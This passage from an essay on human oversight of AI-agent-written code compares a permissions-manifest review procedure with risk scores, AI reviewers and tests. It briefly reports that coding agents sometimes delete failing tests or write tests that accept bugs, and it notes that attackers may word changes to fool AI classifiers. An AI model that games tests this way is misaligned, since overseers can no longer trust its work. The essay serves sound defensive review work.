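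The code and settings that control enforcement belong on the list too. For the exporter, they include `deno.json`, the stored list of approved capabilities and the command that starts the program. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* adds anything that runs automatically during installation, building or deployment. It also recommends close review of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project, because they influence all the code the agents write later.

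How much reading this takes depends on how the agent structures the program. If the posting code is in its own 20-line file, requiring a person to approve changes to that file adds little work. If posting calls are scattered through the program, a person has to read nearly every change.

### A change that adds PDF output

Suppose the managers want the nightly summary as a PDF that lists each supplier's total. The agent writes code that puts the figures on a web page and starts the Chromium browser, without a window, to print the page to a PDF. The diff in `deno.json` is:

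```diff
 "read": ["./invoices"],
-"write": ["./summary.csv"],
-"net": ["accounting.internal:443"]
+"write": ["./summary.csv", "./summary.html"],
+"net": ["accounting.internal:443"],
+"run": ["chromium"]
```

The network line has gained only a comma, which a good review tool would hide. The tool would also show the call path, from `main` through `writePdf` to `Deno.Command`. The reviewer then has several questions:

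- **Did anyone ask for this?** The managers asked for a PDF, not for a browser.
- **What can Chromium do once it starts?** Deno's limits don't apply to it, so it can open the payroll folder and contact any host. LavaMoat's review guide gives a similar warning, listing the ability to start programs among the powers that its own protection doesn't cover.
- **What do the old and new lines allow together?** The web page contains suppliers' names. If the agent's code doesn't convert them to plain text, a supplier could put a script in its own name. Chromium would run the script while printing, and the script could send the other suppliers' totals to an outside server.
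- **Is the manifest still complete?** Chromium writes `summary.pdf` itself, so the manifest has no line for the one file that the managers wanted.
- **Can the exporter do the job without it?** A JavaScript library can build a simple PDF in memory, without starting a program.

The reviewer rejects the change and asks the agent to use such a library. The new diff is much smaller:

```diff
-"write": ["./summary.csv"],
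+"write": ["./summary.csv", "./summary.pdf"],
```

The library would normally share the exporter's permissions, so the reviewer also asks the agent to run it in a Web Worker with none.

`deno.json` doesn't record the worker's permissions, so the reviewer reads the code that starts the worker, which might be 15 lines, before approving this version. Nobody reads the code that lays out the page, but somebody checks a finished PDF.

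The company gets a plainer document this way. If it needed a browser's layout, it could run Chromium in a container that holds only the web page and has no network access. The reviewer would then read the container's settings instead.

### Gates already in use

Browser extensions have a gate of this kind. When an update to a Chrome extension requires a permission that calls for a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts it. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, the developer Samuel Maddock says he lost them within days. On an average day, about 700 people uninstalled the extension.

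According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, Chrome doesn't disable the extension for users who had already granted the same permission as an optional one. A developer can avoid the disabling by asking users for the permission when they first use a feature that needs it. Requesting every permission in the first release would also avoid it, so developers have the same incentive to over-request that Android created. Chrome also leaves users to decide whether to accept the new permission, and few of them could judge the code behind it.

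When an update changes an app's fixed permissions, the Linux app store Flathub holds it for its own reviewers to decide on, according to Blaede's *Flathub Safety*. Developers must justify broad permissions when they first submit an app, and automated tests block some dangerous ones outright. In the forum thread *Security of unverified flatpaks*, a user asks what would happen if an established contributor changed the address Flathub gets an app's source code from. The published list of changes that trigger human review doesn't include changes to that address. Malicious code from a new address might need no new permissions, so source addresses should be part of the code that people always read.

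Software companies more often use estimated risk to decide which changes people review. Meta's Diff Risk Score is an AI model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious failure in the company's products (Meta, 2025). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that uses this score to decide which changes can skip human review. Fixed rules exclude some code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law, and an AI reviewer checks most of the changes. A recurring AI task qualifies only after 60 days without causing an incident. Approved changes from automated sources wait before merging, so a person can still object.

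RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one-third the rate. These changes looked safer to begin with, so the lower rates don't show that removing human review was harmless. Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not a causal estimate.

The web-hosting company Vercel uses an AI model to label each pull request high or low risk. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the monorepo receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person always reviews changes to logins, payments, security and infrastructure, as well as changes to more than about 100 files. During the trial, none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

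Vercel's reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week each to about five. They raised security concerns in 27% of their reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6%, which suggests they used some of the extra time well. But the trial's one incident came from a change the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved. Vercel sells related AI tools, and reverts are a crude measure of harm. A company with a similar system could add "the manifest grew" as another fixed rule. An attacker might word a change to fool an AI classifier, but the wording wouldn't affect a comparison of the old and new manifests.

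### What the procedure saves and what it misses

Suppose a team has 400 changes a week, as Vercel's project does, and each takes 20 minutes to review. Suppose also that 2% of the changes add a capability, the rate McClintock and Dethridge found in Go package updates, and another 8% touch code on the always-read list. The team would then read 40 changes in about 13 hours a week, compared with 133 hours for all 400.

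The share of harmful changes that the team would catch depends on four more numbers. The values for *m* and *a* are guesses, and the other two come from the MITRE sorting and the code-review experiments described earlier:

- *v*, the share of harmful changes that alter the manifest, is 12%.
- *m*, the chance that a reviewer catches a bad request, is 50%.
- *a*, the share of the other harmful changes that touch always-read code, is 8%, which assumes that harm is no more common there than elsewhere.
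- *c*, the chance that someone reading the code catches a harmful change, is 46%.

The share caught is then:

v × m + (1 − v) × a × c = 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.08 × 0.46 ≈ 9%

Reading every change would catch 46% of the harmful ones, but it would take 133 hours, which few teams have. If this team spent its 13 hours reading 40 changes at random, it would catch 4.6%. The procedure catches roughly twice as many in the same time, but still misses about nine in ten. These figures count only what people catch, and the sandbox would also limit the damage from some of the flaws they miss.

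Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Range tried | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| *v*, harm that alters the manifest | 12% to 98% | 9% to 49% |
| *a*, other harm in always-read code | 8% to 50% | 9% to 26% |
| *m*, bad requests that reviewers catch | 14% to 90% | 5% to 14% |
| *c*, harm that code readers catch | 21% to 62% | 7% to 10% |

The share of harmful changes that alter the manifest matters most. The 12% describes ordinary software flaws, while the 98% comes from attacks that Cesarano and colleagues planted, all of which needed access to files, the network or other parts of the system. They excluded logic errors and weakened input checks from their study. For attacks like the planted ones, the share caught depends almost entirely on the reviewer. With *v* at 98%, it rises from about 14% to 88% as *m* goes from 14% to 90%.

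The share of changes that add capabilities affects only the workload. If it were 10% instead of 2%, the team would read 72 changes in 24 hours.

A risk score might find more of the ordinary mistakes. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of Meta's score with the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The manifest procedure also selects 10% of changes, but it would send a reader only 19% of the harmful ones. If a score could find 60% of the harmful changes that the manifest misses, using both would raise the share caught to at least 30%, for at most 27 hours of reading. However, Meta's figure covers production incidents, and a score trained on past incidents may not recognize a deliberate attack.

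### Other ways to check AI-written code

OWASP argues for reading everything and wants a person to take responsibility for every AI-written change. A human reader can notice that a program does the wrong job, especially after talking to the people who asked for it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of agents' instruction files and found that AI reviewers raised fewer than 4% of the concerns that people raised. In one case, the human reviewer objected that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, while an AI reviewer praised the folder structure.

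But requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee a careful reading. Before Vercel's trial, people approved more than half of the project's pull requests without writing a comment. InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era* describes Artie Shevchenko's proposed compromise, in which small teams could skip human review of low-risk changes and let the people responsible for a piece of code merge their own changes after an AI review.

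Others would hand most of the reading to AI. In *Nobody is going to read the code*, David Loker (2026), who works for the AI code review company CodeRabbit, predicted in May that most developers would stop looking at code within 12 months. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, partly because the best agents could resolve over 70% of the issues in a standard benchmark by late 2025. That evidence is indirect, because it is easier to check whether an agent has resolved a known issue than whether it has found an unknown one.

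*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, makes a more modest case, presenting automated review as one of several safeguards. OpenAI runs its reviewer on all internal pull requests. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

Tests of AI reviewers give very different results. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) the best AI reviewer found about a third of known defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best one found 71.9% of bugs, up from 47.7% for a model tested in February. People had caught half of the bugs in that test before merging and missed the other half. The AI reviewer found 80% of the bugs that people had caught and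 64% of those they had missed, so a person and the AI together would have caught about 82% of all the bugs. AI reviewers did worse on large industrial projects.

An AI reviewer is therefore much more likely than a manifest to reveal that the exporter counts canceled invoices. Its findings also depend on what its developers tell it to look for. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes several specialized AI reviewers that all check what "user-facing behavior" would break if the change were wrong. This check could miss the exporter sending a copy of every invoice to a stranger's server, because its users would notice nothing.

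In *Agentic Code Quality*, Addy Osmani (2026) wants automatic checks to do most of the reviewing, with people stepping in when a check fails. These checks include tests, security scans and *mutation testing*, in which a tool changes the code to see whether the tests fail. If the tool removed the exporter's rule about canceled invoices and every test still passed, the tests would need a case for that rule.

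OWASP warns that agents sometimes delete failing tests or write tests that treat a bug as correct, so tests from the agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance. Even proofs, like those in Onus, don't cover requirements that nobody wrote down.

The methods would probably do as follows on four possible faults in the exporter:

| Fault | Reading all the code | AI review | Tests or proofs | Manifest procedure |
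|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts canceled invoices | May catch it | Probably catches it | Catch it if someone stated the rule | Misses it |
| Starts Chromium to make a PDF | May catch it | May catch it | Probably miss it | Sends it to a reviewer |
| Contacts a new host on one hidden date | Probably misses it if well hidden | May catch it | Probably miss it | Blocks it |
| Groups invoices by date of issue when the managers meant date of arrival | Catches it if the reader knows what they meant | Probably misses it | Miss it if the tests repeat the error | Misses it |

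A team can combine these methods, since tests and AI review need little human time. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 72% of harmful changes and the manifest procedure catches 9%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they would catch about 75%, so for ordinary mistakes the manifest adds little to a good AI reviewer. It adds more when an attacker has written the code to fool that reviewer, because the sandbox still blocks any host or program that isn't in the manifest.
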